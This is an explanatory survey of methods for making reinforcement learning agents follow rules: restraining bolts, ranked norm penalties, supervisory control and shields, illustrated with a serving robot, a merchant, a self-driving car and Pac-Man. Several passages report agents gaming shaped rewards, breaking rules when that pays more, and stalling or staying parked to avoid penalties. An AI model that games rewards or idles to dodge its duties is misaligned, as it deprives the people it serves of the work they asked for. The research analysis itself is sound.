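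| Task | Agent's abilities | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, 4 × 6 bricks | Moves and shoots | 5 minutes | Cleared columns in order |
| *Breakout*, 4 × 5 bricks | Moves only | 1 hour | Cleared columns in order |
| *Sapientino*, two cells per color | Moves in four directions | 3 minutes | 14 correct visits of 14 |
| *Sapientino*, three cells per color | Turns and drives | 1 hour | 21 correct visits of 21 |
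| Party, two guests | Moves, grasps and delivers | 3 minutes | 4 correct deliveries of 4 |

These results are good evidence that the method can work with quite different rules and agents. They are weaker evidence of how reliably or quickly it works, because De Giacomo and colleagues chose each time limit so that the agent would always find a policy that satisfied the rule. These policies were generally not optimal. The times come from unoptimized code, so better code could reduce them.

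The experimenters also gave the agents part of the extra reward early, as the automaton moved towards acceptance, a technique called *reward shaping*. Without this, a party robot would have to make four correct deliveries, largely by chance, before it received any extra reward. The experimenters left out the details of the shaping for lack of space. The omission matters to anyone who wants to build a bolt, because with badly designed shaping an agent can learn to collect the early rewards without finishing the task.

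*Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) briefly summarizes the method as converting the formulas and then learning over the enlarged state space. It also reports the *Minecraft* results missing from the 2019 paper. In those experiments, two agents learned ten tasks in runs of 5 and 15 minutes.

De Giacomo and colleagues point out in the summary that the agent needs only one extra variable, such as a whole number, to hold the automaton's state, and that this variable works for any bolt. A manufacturer could leave such an input free on every robot it sells. But the number 3 might mean "the mother has eaten" with one bolt and "failed" with another, so the robot would still have to learn a new policy for each.

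### Learning the rule from an expert

Some people can do a job well but can't write down what makes it right. An experienced waiter, for example, might be unable to write a formula for serving a whole party correctly. *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) tries to obtain the bolt from the expert's behavior.

The expert performs the task many times and classifies each attempt as good or bad. The bolt's sensors record each attempt as a sequence of facts, which the expert never sees. A program then uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, to build an automaton that accepts all the good sequences and none of the bad ones. Finally, the experimenters attach the new bolt to a learner and train the learner in the usual way.

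The automaton reads facts about the results of actions, not the actions themselves, so the expert and the learner can act in different ways. In *Breakout*, the expert shot the bricks, while the learner had to hit them with the ball. In *Minecraft*, the expert could jump straight to any tool or material, while the learner had to turn and walk. According to *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, the WhiteMech research group's account of the experiments, the two agents' actions must still be related, but the relationship can be loose and nobody has to state it.

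The examples were very simple. In *Sapientino*, the only good sequence was red, green, blue. The bad ones included doing nothing, visiting only blue, and visiting green twice. WhiteMech reports that the learned automaton was typically close to the original rule but not identical to it. The experimenters could tell because they had written the rule themselves and checked the learner's final behavior against it.

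A host who uses this method because she can't write the rule has nothing to check the result against. The automaton is guaranteed to match the expert's judgments only on the attempts it was built from. If nobody at those parties ever refilled a glass, it might treat a refill for a child as acceptable. The host could at least check its states and transitions for such mistakes, which would be harder if the program had produced only a numerical reward function.

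### A condition missing from the theorem

The proof that the robot needs no further memory begins with a process whose state includes s, q and the bolt's facts ℓ. De Giacomo and colleagues then try to remove ℓ, which the robot can't observe. To do this, they replace

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) with P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a).

The left side is the probability of the next automaton states, robot state and facts, given the current ones and the robot's action. The right side leaves out the current facts. The stated reason is that q′ can be worked out from q and ℓ′ without knowing ℓ. That is correct, but the probability of a particular s′ and ℓ′ may still depend on ℓ, so it doesn't justify leaving out ℓ.

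In the party experiment, the robot couldn't tell the guests apart, but each guest always sat in the same place, so learning about the places was enough.

Suppose instead that the only guests are a mother and her nine-year-old daughter, who choose between two seats at random each evening. The host wants both to have a snack before either has a drink. Then the mother should get wine and the daughter juice. The robot takes a snack to the left-hand seat, and the automaton records which guest has eaten. The robot then takes a snack to the right-hand seat, and the automaton records that both guests have eaten. The robot is now at the right-hand seat with an empty gripper, and its inputs are the same whichever guest is sitting there.

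A policy based on those inputs has to choose a drink and a seat without knowing who is there, so it will get the first drink wrong on half of the evenings. A robot that remembers which seat it was visiting when the automaton recorded the mother's snack would know where she is sitting, and could serve both drinks correctly every time. The theorem therefore fails for this party, because a policy with memory succeeds twice as often as the best policy without it. If the guests swap seats during the evening, the robot also has to notice them moving.

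The theorem does hold if

P(q′, s′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′ | q, s, a)

for every combination of facts ℓ that can occur together with q and s. In words, the robot's state and the automaton's state must already contain everything about the hidden facts that affects what the robot and the automaton will do next. Fixed seats meet this condition, and so does *Sapientino*, where the colors of the cells never change.

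*Breakout* doesn't seem to meet this condition. The ball bounces off a brick if the brick is still there and carries on if it isn't. The agent's own state doesn't include the bricks, and an automaton for this rule only has to track completed columns, so the ball can move differently in two situations that look identical to the agent. The agents learned to clear the columns anyway, so learning can succeed even when the condition fails. But the designer no longer has a proof that the best policy without memory is as good as any other.

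De Giacomo and colleagues say in a footnote that their assumptions are loose because one can enlarge the set of facts as needed. This helps with an earlier step of the proof, where s and ℓ together must determine the probabilities of what happens next, which adding the seating plan to ℓ would achieve. But the proof then discards ℓ, including the seating plan, so enlarging ℓ doesn't help with the later step.

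The follow-up papers don't supply the missing condition. The 2020 summary repeats the theorem and refers readers to the 2019 proof. The poster for the imitation work by De Giacomo and colleagues comes a little closer, by allowing the agents' observations and actions to differ as long as they make the task solvable. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, a 2023 workshop paper by Varricchione, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, also cites the 2019 result without qualification.

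That paper and its 2024 successor, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues' *Pure-Past Action Masking*, do help by changing the construction. Their bolts remove forbidden actions instead of adding reward, and the learner's state includes the current facts that appear in the rules. In their party rule, one of those facts is whether the robot is in the same place as a particular guest. A robot carrying wine could walk to the left-hand seat, find the daughter there, and go to the other one. It still couldn't know the seating plan from across the room. Varricchione and colleagues leave the general problem of agents and bolts that can observe only part of what matters to future work.

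A designer who suspects such hidden facts could give the robot a memory or tell it who is sitting where. But sending the robot more information makes it less independent of the bolt, and that independence was one of the method's attractions.

### Why the robot may still break the rule

De Giacomo and colleagues promise only that the agent will conform "as much as possible". The bolt never prevents an action during training, so the robot learns that wine is wrong for a certain guest by serving it to her and not getting the reward. Varricchione and colleagues repeated the party experiment with four guests, some of them children, and trained the robot ten times for 4,000 episodes each. The median number of violations with the original kind of bolt was 164.5. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but they could if the robot were trained in a real home.

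Training doesn't guarantee obedience afterwards either. A bolt may contain any facts or formulas, so someone can write a rule that the robot has no means of satisfying. For example, the host might demand that every guest have a drink within ten seconds of arriving, when the robot needs thirty seconds to cross the room.

Even when the robot can satisfy the rule, its best policy may be to break it, because the robot maximizes its total reward and the bolt contributes only part of that. Suppose again that each delivery earns 10 and satisfying the rule earns 100. With two guests, an obedient robot makes four deliveries and receives 140, if we ignore discounting. If the party continues after a violation, a robot that keeps bringing drinks to whoever is nearest might make twenty deliveries and receive 200. The host would have to raise the extra reward above 160 to make obedience the better policy.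 To choose that number, she needs to know how much the robot could earn by breaking the rule over a whole evening, as well as the reward for one delivery.

In the experiments, a violation ended the episode, so the agent couldn't collect any more reward. A real party continues after a robot makes a mistake, so a designer who trains in such a simulator may underestimate how much reward it takes to make the robot follow the rule.

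The robot may also accept a small risk of breaking the rule. If a shortcut adds 3 units of delivery reward but raises the chance of a violation by two percentage points, it reduces the expected extra reward by 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut.

The reward also depends on the bolt's sensor readings. If the camera misidentifies a tall fifteen-year-old as an adult, the robot gets the full reward for bringing him wine, and more training will only reinforce that behavior.

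A cautious host might want to prove before the party that the finished policy obeys the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues explain that this is possible in principle with *model checking*, in which a program examines every way a system could behave. She would first need a model of how the robot's actions affect the bolt's facts, for example which movements put a glass in front of a child. Their method doesn't require this model during learning, so someone would still have to build it for the proof.

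The bolt also gives the robot little guidance after a mistake. Once the robot has served wine to the nine-year-old, the automaton stays in its failed state for the rest of the evening. The robot can no longer earn the extra reward, so it loses nothing by serving her another glass or serving one to her brother. The host can limit the damage by writing a separate rule for each guest. The robot would then still have a reason to treat the brother correctly, but not to refuse the girl a second glass.

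## Penalising violations, ranking rules and measuring the cost

Under the Sapienza bolt, a robot that has already broken its rule loses no more reward by breaking it again, and a robot that has had no occasion to break the rule may still collect reward. Neufeld and colleagues, at the Vienna University of Technology, address both faults with a *normative restraining bolt*, which deducts reward each time the agent violates a *norm*, a rule about what ought to be done. The bolt has to keep working when people break norms, make exceptions to them or rank some above others.

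### Reward for doing nothing

Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account of this work for general readers, gives the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In LTLf, the rule is □(pedestrians → stop). An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so the car satisfies the rule at every step when there are no pedestrians. A bolt that rewards each of these steps gives the car an incentive to prolong its trip, just as it gives the serving robot an incentive to prolong the party.

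A designer might hope to avoid this by choosing the size of the reward carefully. Neufeld and colleagues worked through a case in which no size is right. A simulated merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. It earns 50 points for collecting an item and 100 for unloading it at the market. A rule forbids taking wood from trees, and the bolt pays r points for every step at which the merchant is not breaking it. The merchant starts in an area where bandits attack, and it can do one of three things:

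- **Obey.** It fights its way out, collects ore and sells it. This is worth 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- **Disobey.** It also collects and sells wood, which is worth 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- **Stall.** It stays with the bandits, tries to escape 15 times without success, and then loses 50 points. This is worth r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, obeying is better than disobeying only if the reward r is above 103.1, and better than stalling only if r is below 60.0. No value of r meets both conditions. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the merchant's main job.

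Suppose the bolt instead deducts r points when the merchant takes wood, and otherwise leaves its reward unchanged. Obeying is worth 75.4 points and stalling −10.3, whatever the penalty. Disobeying is worth 143.0 − 0.656r, so obedience is the best policy for any penalty above 103.1, however large.

The merchant no longer gains anything by stalling here. In other situations, though, the easiest way for an agent to avoid breaking a rule may still be to do very little.

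### Formulas for violations

The formulas now describe what counts as a violation. Each begins with ◇ ("eventually"), because a violation can happen at any point in the trace.

| Norm | Violation formula | Example at the party |
|---|---|---|
| Plain obligation: α whenever β | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | A minor's drink must be free of alcohol |
| Maintenance obligation: after β, keep α true until δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | Once the baby is asleep, stay quiet until it wakes |
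| Achievement obligation: after β, make α true before δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | Once a guest has arrived, offer a drink before the speeches |
| Permission: an exception to a plain obligation when κ is also true | ◇(β ∧ κ ∧ ¬α) | A seventeen-year-old may have cider if a parent has agreed |
| Duty arising from a violation ν: α whenever ν has just happened | ◇(ν ∧ ¬α) | After giving a minor alcohol, alert the host at once |

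A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so the plain formula covers it too. The facts in these formulas can include the agent's own actions, so a rule can forbid taking wood as well as having it.

Under the achievement formula, a violation requires the deadline δ to arrive. If the deadline is a speech and nobody gives one, a robot that offers no drinks has not violated the norm. This is reasonable when the host controls the deadline, but a robot that controls it could avoid a violation by making sure it never arrives.

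A permission works by cancelling a penalty. Neufeld and colleagues deducted 100 points whenever the merchant took wood, but gave them back if it was carrying no wood at the time. The merchant learned to take wood once and then stop.

Logicians call a duty that arises from a violation a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. These duties are common in ordinary life. Robohub gives the example of a driver who must keep 10 meters from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind comes too close, the driver should slow down to leave more space in front.

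Such duties disappear if someone joins all the rules into one formula. "Never give a minor alcohol, and if you do, alert the host" becomes

□¬ν ∧ □(ν → alert)

This is equivalent to □¬ν alone, because if ν never happens, the second part is automatically true. A robot that has served the wine has failed the whole formula, whether or not it alerts the host. With a separate penalty for each norm, the robot is still penalised less if it alerts her.

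Neufeld and colleagues tested this with two rules. The first forbade the merchant to enter dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5. The second required it to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it there, with a penalty of 120 for refusing. They forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It could avoid a second dangerous area, and it went around, even though the direct route offered more to collect.

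The merchant avoided the second area only because the bolt could penalize it again. An automaton for a violation formula never leaves its final state by itself, so the bolt has to reset it. After a violation of a plain or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its starting state. Under a plain obligation, this gives a robot that has served wine to a nine-year-old a reason to refuse her a second glass. After a violation of a maintenance obligation, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the norm is still in force. For example, a robot that has woken the baby's brother should still keep quiet for the baby.

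### From a ranking to penalties

The 2024 method leaves the designer to find the penalties by trial and error, which is awkward when norms conflict. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), calculate them from a ranking of the norms instead. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps a separate estimate for each thing it is supposed to achieve. The agent's work is one objective, and avoiding violations of each norm is another. In every state, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

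Q(s, a) − r₁N₁(s, a) − … − rₘNₘ(s, a)

Here s includes the states of the automata, Q is the reward the agent expects from its work, Nᵢ is the number of times it expects to violate norm i, and rᵢ is the penalty for each violation. Later violations count for less, just as later rewards do.

In an *ordered normative restraining bolt*, the designer supplies only the ranking of the norms. The best policy has the fewest discounted violations of the top norm. If several policies tie, the one with the fewest discounted violations of the next norm is best, and so on. The agent's work matters only when choosing between policies that tie on every norm.

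A program takes two steps to find penalties that produce this policy. It first uses *convex hull value iteration* to list the policies that would be best under some choice of penalties. It then uses *linear programming*, a standard method for minimizing a sum subject to inequalities, to find the smallest penalties under which the desired policy beats every other policy on the list.

Suppose the list for the party robot has four policies:

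| Policy | Times a minor gets wine | Times the robot blocks the door | Reward from work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 75 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 110 |

The host wants policy A. To beat B, the penalty for blocking the door must exceed 15. To beat C, the penalty for serving wine to a minor must exceed 30. Penalties of 16 and 31 meet both requirements, but D, which incurs both penalties, is then worth 110 − 47 = 63, more than A's 60. The two penalties must therefore also add up to more than 50, which a designer who set them one at a time could easily miss. Penalties of 18 and 33 meet all three requirements.

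The size of a penalty doesn't necessarily reflect the norm's importance. In one of the 2025 experiments, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, but the only way to the market led through one. The program computed a penalty of 15.5 for the top norm and 57.5 for the second. The top norm needed only the smaller penalty, presumably because reaching the market also earned the merchant money. The second needed a larger one to outweigh the value of the goods in another dangerous area. The merchant went through the unavoidable area, avoided the other, and arrived before sunset. When Neufeld and colleagues gave it only the norm about dangerous areas, it circled near its home until time ran out.

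They prove that if the norms never conflict, meaning that every state offers at least one action that is best for all of them, an agent can minimise its discounted violations of every norm at once. If the norms do conflict, the ranking determines which norm takes priority, and the computed penalties ensure that the best policy follows that ranking.

This guarantee is stronger than the original bolt's, but it applies only to an agent that has learned an optimal policy, and only to violations that the labelling function detects. Later violations are also discounted, so a policy can have the lowest discounted total without having the fewest violations. With γ at 0.9, for example, two violations after ten steps count as 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, while one violation now counts as 1.

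Keeping separate estimates makes it easier to change the rules. To suspend a norm, the designer sets its penalty to zero, and the agent then ignores that norm. She may have to recompute the other penalties, but she can reuse the list of policies. In a test, a permission to take wood came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and then left the trees alone.

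The company with 30 sites could use this to switch norms on and off at each one without the new training that the original bolt would require. The company would still have to train the robot on any norm it left out at the start. Because the robot learned its estimates while following the old rules, its choices after a change may not be the best available.

The main practical obstacle is the size of the list of policies, which can contain up to |A|^|S| entries, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With five actions and 20 states, that is about 95 trillion. The list is usually much shorter, but computing the two penalties for the merchant's trip to the market still took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. Value iteration also normally requires the probabilities of moving between states to be known in advance, whereas ordinary reinforcement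 learning doesn't.

### The car that never leaves the garage

A strict ranking has another problem, which more memory wouldn't solve. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, so the policy with the fewest violations is to ignore the passenger and stay in the garage, where there is no risk.

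Suppose a trip in a self-driving car is worth 10 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision. If a collision carries a penalty of P, driving is worth 10 − P/10,000, so the car stays parked when P is above 100,000. A designer can keep the car usable by setting a lower penalty. A strict ranking that puts avoiding collisions first ignores the trip's value whenever driving carries more risk than staying parked, so the car would stay parked even if the risk were one in a billion and the passenger were on her way to hospital.

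Suppose the car can also drive more carefully, on a slower trip that is worth 9 and has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a collision. If the penalty is below 12,500, the car drives fast. Between 12,500 and 450,000 it drives slowly, and above 450,000 it stays in the garage. A wide range of penalties produces careful driving, but the designer can only find it by deciding how much risk a trip is worth. One attraction of a ranking is that she may not want to weigh collisions against trips, but a ranking amounts to setting the penalty so high that no trip could justify the risk.

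Neufeld and colleagues replace the strict ranking with a score for the behavior of a whole policy:

ζ = average reward ÷ highest possible reward + the sum over all norms i of b^w(i) × (1 − average violations of i ÷ most possible violations of i)

Here w(i) is the rank of norm i, with higher numbers for more important norms, and b controls how much more an important norm counts than a minor one. Two norms can share a rank. If b is large enough, the score reproduces the strict ranking. With a smaller b, a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight decline on a major one.

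For the car with only the fast trip, driving scores 1 + b(1 − 0.0001) and staying parked scores b, so the car leaves the garage as long as b is below 10,000. Neufeld and colleagues set b to 10.

They then search for penalties that lead to a high score. The program trains agents with one set of penalties, measures how they behave, and uses the results to choose the next set. Each search tried 100 sets, with penalties between 50 and 5,000, and trained five agents on each set. The longest training run for one agent took about five hours on a single processor core, so a search with runs of that length would take about 100 × 5 × 5 = 2,500 core-hours. For the merchant, the search found different penalties from the 2025 calculation, but they led to the same policy.

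The search needs far less memory than the full list of policies, but the proof no longer applies, so the best set it has tried may not be the best possible. The designer also still has to choose b and the ranks.

A ranking also can't anticipate every situation in which breaking a rule would be right. A party robot with orders to stay out of the bedrooms should probably go in if it detects smoke. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) proposes a bolt that treats norms as arising from human values and permits a violation when those values justify it. This could make a robot more sensible in emergencies. But the host, who may have wanted a bolt because she didn't trust the robot's judgment, would then have to trust it to decide when her rules apply.

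### *Pac-Man* with rules

Neufeld and colleagues tested their search on a version of the arcade game *Pac-Man*. The agent moves through a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts, and can choose to stop. It gets 10 points for each pellet and 500 for winning by eating them all, and it loses 1 point per step. If a ghost catches it, it loses 500 points and the game ends. After eating one of two power pellets, it can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 1,795.

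The experimenters used four norms in various combinations:

- **Vegan:** never eat a ghost.
- **Blue permission:** eating the blue ghost is allowed. Together with the vegan norm, this makes the agent "vegetarian", so that only the orange ghost is forbidden.
- **Hungry:** eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- **Penalty:** after eating a ghost, stop for a turn.

The experiments used two learning algorithms based on neural networks. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best one, while *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. The networks received 83 facts about the game, such as the locations of the ghosts and the nearest food, along with the states of the automata. Each result is an average over 20 separately trained agents, with 10,000 games each.

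In the table below, "ghosts eaten" includes both permitted and forbidden ghosts. The last column is the average score minus 200 points for each ghost eaten.

| Norms | Learner | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score | Score without ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 84.2% | 1,490 | 748 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 85.2% | 1,498 | 770 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 | 867 |
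| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 | 838 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 1.96 | 89.9% | 1,214 | 822 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 0.76 | 87.7% | 963 | 812 |

The vegan norm worked very well with both learners. The DQN agents ate 3.71 ghosts per game without it and 0.009 with it, or about one ghost every 112 games. That rate would be excellent for many purposes, but a host might not accept a robot that serves wine to a child at one party in 112.

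During the search for the vegan penalty, larger penalties reduced both violations and score until both leveled off. The best penalty was 1,637, about eight times what a ghost is worth. Raising it further didn't have the effect it would have on the car, because *Pac-Man* agents can win without eating ghosts.

Neufeld and colleagues also compared their results with two methods that use a planner to correct the agent's choices. Under the vegan norm, agents trained with these methods ate 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game, compared with 0.009 or fewer for agents trained with the bolt. The results were closer under the vegetarian norms, where one of the planning methods had 0.03 violations and the bolt had 0.02 with PPO and 0.05 with DQN. The planning methods need an abstract model of the game and the bolt does not, but the bolt's agents had more training.

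### Forgone gain and lost ability

The DQN agents' average score fell 42 percent under the vegan norm, from 1,490 to 869, but their win rate rose from 84 to 93 percent. The score alone is therefore a misleading measure of how the bolt affected their performance.

The unrestricted agents got about half their points from ghosts. Under the vegan norm, the agents ate an average of 0.009 ghosts per game instead of 3.71, which lost them 740 points. Their score fell by only 621, so they must have earned 119 more points per game from everything else.

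Most of that gain came from winning more. A win adds 500 points and a loss subtracts 500, so turning a loss into a win adds 1,000. If every game the agent doesn't win is a loss, raising the win rate by 8.9 percentage points adds about 89 points per game. The other 30 points presumably came from eating more pellets or taking fewer steps. The same calculation for PPO gives 728 points lost from ghosts and a 660-point drop in score, so those agents gained 68 points elsewhere.

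A restriction can reduce an agent's score in two ways. *Forgone gain* is reward that the agent could have obtained only by breaking the rule. *Capability cost* is the loss in performance on permitted work. The vegan norm had a large forgone gain and, on these figures, no capability cost. Forgone gain is often the purpose of a restriction. For example, a host who forbids wine for children should expect the robot to deliver less wine.

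The unrestricted agents may have won less often because they took risks to chase ghosts. They were trying to get points, and for 200 points it can be worth accepting up to a 20 percent risk of turning a win into a loss. The experiment doesn't show how often they could have won if winning had been their only aim, so it doesn't show that the norm made the agents more skillful.

Another way to separate the two is to compare each agent's score with the best score its rules allow. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), an earlier work on norms in *Pac-Man*, gives this limit as 599 for an agent that doesn't eat the ghost in a maze with one ghost and 11 pellets. For the larger maze, the maximum of 1,795 appears to include 800 points for eating ghosts four times, since each of the two power pellets lets the agent eat both ghosts. Without those points, the limit would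 be 995. The vegan DQN agents scored 87 percent of this lower limit, and the unrestricted agents scored 83 percent of the full 1,795.

The vegetarian results do show a loss of capability in the PPO agents. The vegetarian norms allowed agents to eat the blue ghost, but the PPO agents ate it only 0.73 times per game with the norms, compared with 1.82 times without any. They lost about 217 points per game that they were allowed to earn. The DQN agents ate it slightly more often with the norms than without, 1.90 times instead of 1.85.

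Neufeld and colleagues think the PPO agents had trouble using the facts they received to tell the ghosts apart. Such an agent can avoid the penalty by leaving both ghosts alone. Similarly, a robot with a poor camera might refuse wine to everyone who looks young. The DQN agents had the same rule and the same facts without this loss, so a designer could try a different learning algorithm or better information about color before relaxing the rule.

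### When the norms conflict

An agent can't satisfy both the vegan and hungry norms in a normal game. Eating a ghost breaks the vegan norm, and reaching 100 points without eating one breaks the hungry norm. Neufeld and colleagues ranked the hungry norm higher, so the best an agent could do was eat exactly one ghost early and leave the others alone.

| Norms | Learner | Games that break the hungry norm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
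|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | about 18% |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77.4% |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% |

The PPO agents came close to this ideal, eating 1.03 ghosts per game. They won 81.7 percent of games, compared with 85.2 percent without norms. They scored 909, or about 702 without ghost points, which is 67 less than the unrestricted PPO agents scored on the same basis. This is a modest loss of capability, and some of it may come from having to find a power pellet and a ghost so early in the game.

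The DQN agents' win rate collapsed to about 18 percent. They broke the hungry norm in 41 percent of games and ate a ghost in about 9 percent. So in roughly half of the games they neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points, the deadline for eating one, and therefore broke no norm. They can hardly have won any of those games, since winning alone brings 500 points. Whether they deliberately kept their scores low or were caught early, the norms gave them no reason to do better, so the penalties had much the same effect as on the parked car.

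Using DQN did not make this result inevitable. When the experimenters added the norm about stopping after eating a ghost, they searched for new penalties, and the DQN agents won 77 percent of their games. A third norm shouldn't make the original conflict easier to resolve, so the earlier failure probably had more to do with the penalties or the training than with what the norms required.

Delayed penalties also made learning harder. In a separate experiment, Neufeld and colleagues gave DQN agents images of the game instead of the 83 facts, though the agents still received the automaton states. The agents learned the vegan norm well, eating only 0.0009 ghosts per game. With the hungry norm alone, they won 65 percent of games on average, and the best agents won 86 percent. Without norms, agents won 84 percent. Training failed when the hungry and vegan norms were combined. The penalty for eating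 a ghost is immediate, but the penalty for not eating one comes only when the agent's score reaches 100, long after it has passed up the chance.

Even in the experiments with images, the bolt received the identity of each eaten ghost directly from the game. A bolt that had to recognize the ghost from the images would sometimes penalize the wrong action or miss a violation. The ghosts turn pale when the agent can eat them, which makes the blue one hard to distinguish from the orange one. The agents trained on images broke the vegetarian norms about twice as often as the DQN agents that received the facts.

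## Blocking forbidden actions before they happen

A robot that loses reward for serving wine to a child may serve it anyway, because the penalty is too small or the robot is still learning. A host who can't accept that risk may prefer a device that blocks the action. The device has to act before the violation, so its designer must work out which situations lead to one and which events the device can't prevent. Control engineers studied this problem in factories in the 1980s, long before anyone applied the results to learning machines.

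### What a supervisor can prevent

Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), describe a machine by the events that can happen and their possible orders. One of their examples is a machine that is idle, working or down. It starts work, and then it either finishes and becomes idle again or breaks down and waits for repair. A *supervisor* is a separate device that observes the events and can prevent some of them but, in the basic theory, can't make any happen.

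Suppose the supervisor can withhold the start signal and the repair, but can't control whether the machine finishes or breaks down once it is working. The supervisor can easily enforce a rule against starting the machine while someone is cleaning it. But it can enforce "never break down" only by never letting the machine start. The self-driving car with a strict ranking stayed in its garage for much the same reason.

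A condition called *controllability* separates the two rules. Let L be the set of event sequences that the machine can produce, and let K be the set that the rule permits, including the beginning of every permitted sequence. K is controllable if, for every sequence s in K and every event u that the supervisor can't prevent,

su ∈ L implies su ∈ K

where su is the sequence s followed by u. In words, no event outside the supervisor's power can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one.

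If a rule fails this test, the supervisor has to forbid more than the rule does. Suppose the children stay in the playroom, and the host's rule is that no child may take wine from the robot's tray. The supervisor can't stop a child from reaching for a glass, but it can stop the robot from entering a room, so it has to keep the robot out of the playroom whenever there is wine on the tray. Banning wine from the whole house would also work, but it would forbid more than necessary.

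Engineers call a supervisor *maximally permissive* if it enforces the rule and allows everything that any other supervisor enforcing the rule would allow. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) point out in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that without this requirement, a supervisor can often satisfy the rule trivially by disabling everything it can.

A single best supervisor exists because combining two controllable sets of sequences that are within the rule gives another such set. Every sequence in the combined set comes from one of the original two. If an unpreventable event follows it, the longer sequence is still in that original set, and therefore in the combined one. Combining all such sets gives the largest controllable set within the rule.

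Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* shows how to compute it by repeated pruning. At the party, a program would start with everything the rule permits and remove the situations in which an unpreventable event could break the rule, such as being in the playroom with wine. It would then repeat the step on what remains until a pass removes nothing. If guests sometimes push the robot from the hall into the playroom, for example, the second pass would also remove being in the hall with wine.

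Engineers did not welcome the theory at first. Wonham and colleagues recall a reviewer who said that finite automata had no place in control engineering, and the main paper was not published until it reached a third journal. A more lasting difficulty was the number of states. The computation takes a reasonable time for a given number, but ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰ combined states, or about 9.8 million.

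The supervisor also has to observe enough, or there may be no single best way to restrict the robot. Suppose the robot must not serve wine while a child is in the house. The supervisor can lock the front door to keep children out, but can't detect whether a child has come in. It can either lock the door and allow wine, or leave the door open and forbid wine. Neither option is best, because each allows something the other forbids, and neither can be made less restrictive without breaking the rule.

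Engineers can restore a single best answer by imposing a stricter condition called *normality*, under which the supervisor may prevent only events that it can observe. In this example, the supervisor would have to leave the door open and forbid wine. The host gets a well-defined restriction but loses an option she might have preferred.

### Shields for learning machines

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Before the agent acts, a component called a *shield* blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a forbidden state. The agent can learn any behavior that uses the remaining actions, and the shield's designer doesn't need to know how the agent learns.

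One example is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 liters. The agent opens and closes a valve, and tries to find the water level that uses the least energy. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 liters flow out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds so that it doesn't wear out.

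A program builds the shield in four steps:

1. **Model.** The designer writes a coarse model of the tank, called an *abstraction*. It contains the limits on the flows but leaves out the energy use, which doesn't affect safety. It has to include everything that the real tank might do.
2. **Game.** The program combines the abstraction with an automaton for the rule and treats the result as a game. The environment chooses what happens to the water level, and the agent chooses what to do with the valve. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches a forbidden state. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
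3. **Winning region.** The program finds all the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, however the environment plays.
4. **Blocking.** While the agent is running, the shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

The shield for the tank forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters. If the agent opened it at 94, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 liters could flow in while nothing flowed out, filling the tank. From 93 liters, the level can reach only 99. The shield also won't let the agent close the valve below 4 liters, because 3 liters could drain away before the agent could open it again.

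The designer wrote only the limits of 0 and 100, not these numbers, and the program calculated how early the shield had to act. The environment in the game corresponds to Ramadge and Wonham's unpreventable events, and the winning region is what remains after the pruning.

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first, then substitutes a safe action if the choice was unsafe. It can work with an agent that has finished training, and the agent doesn't need any information about the shield.

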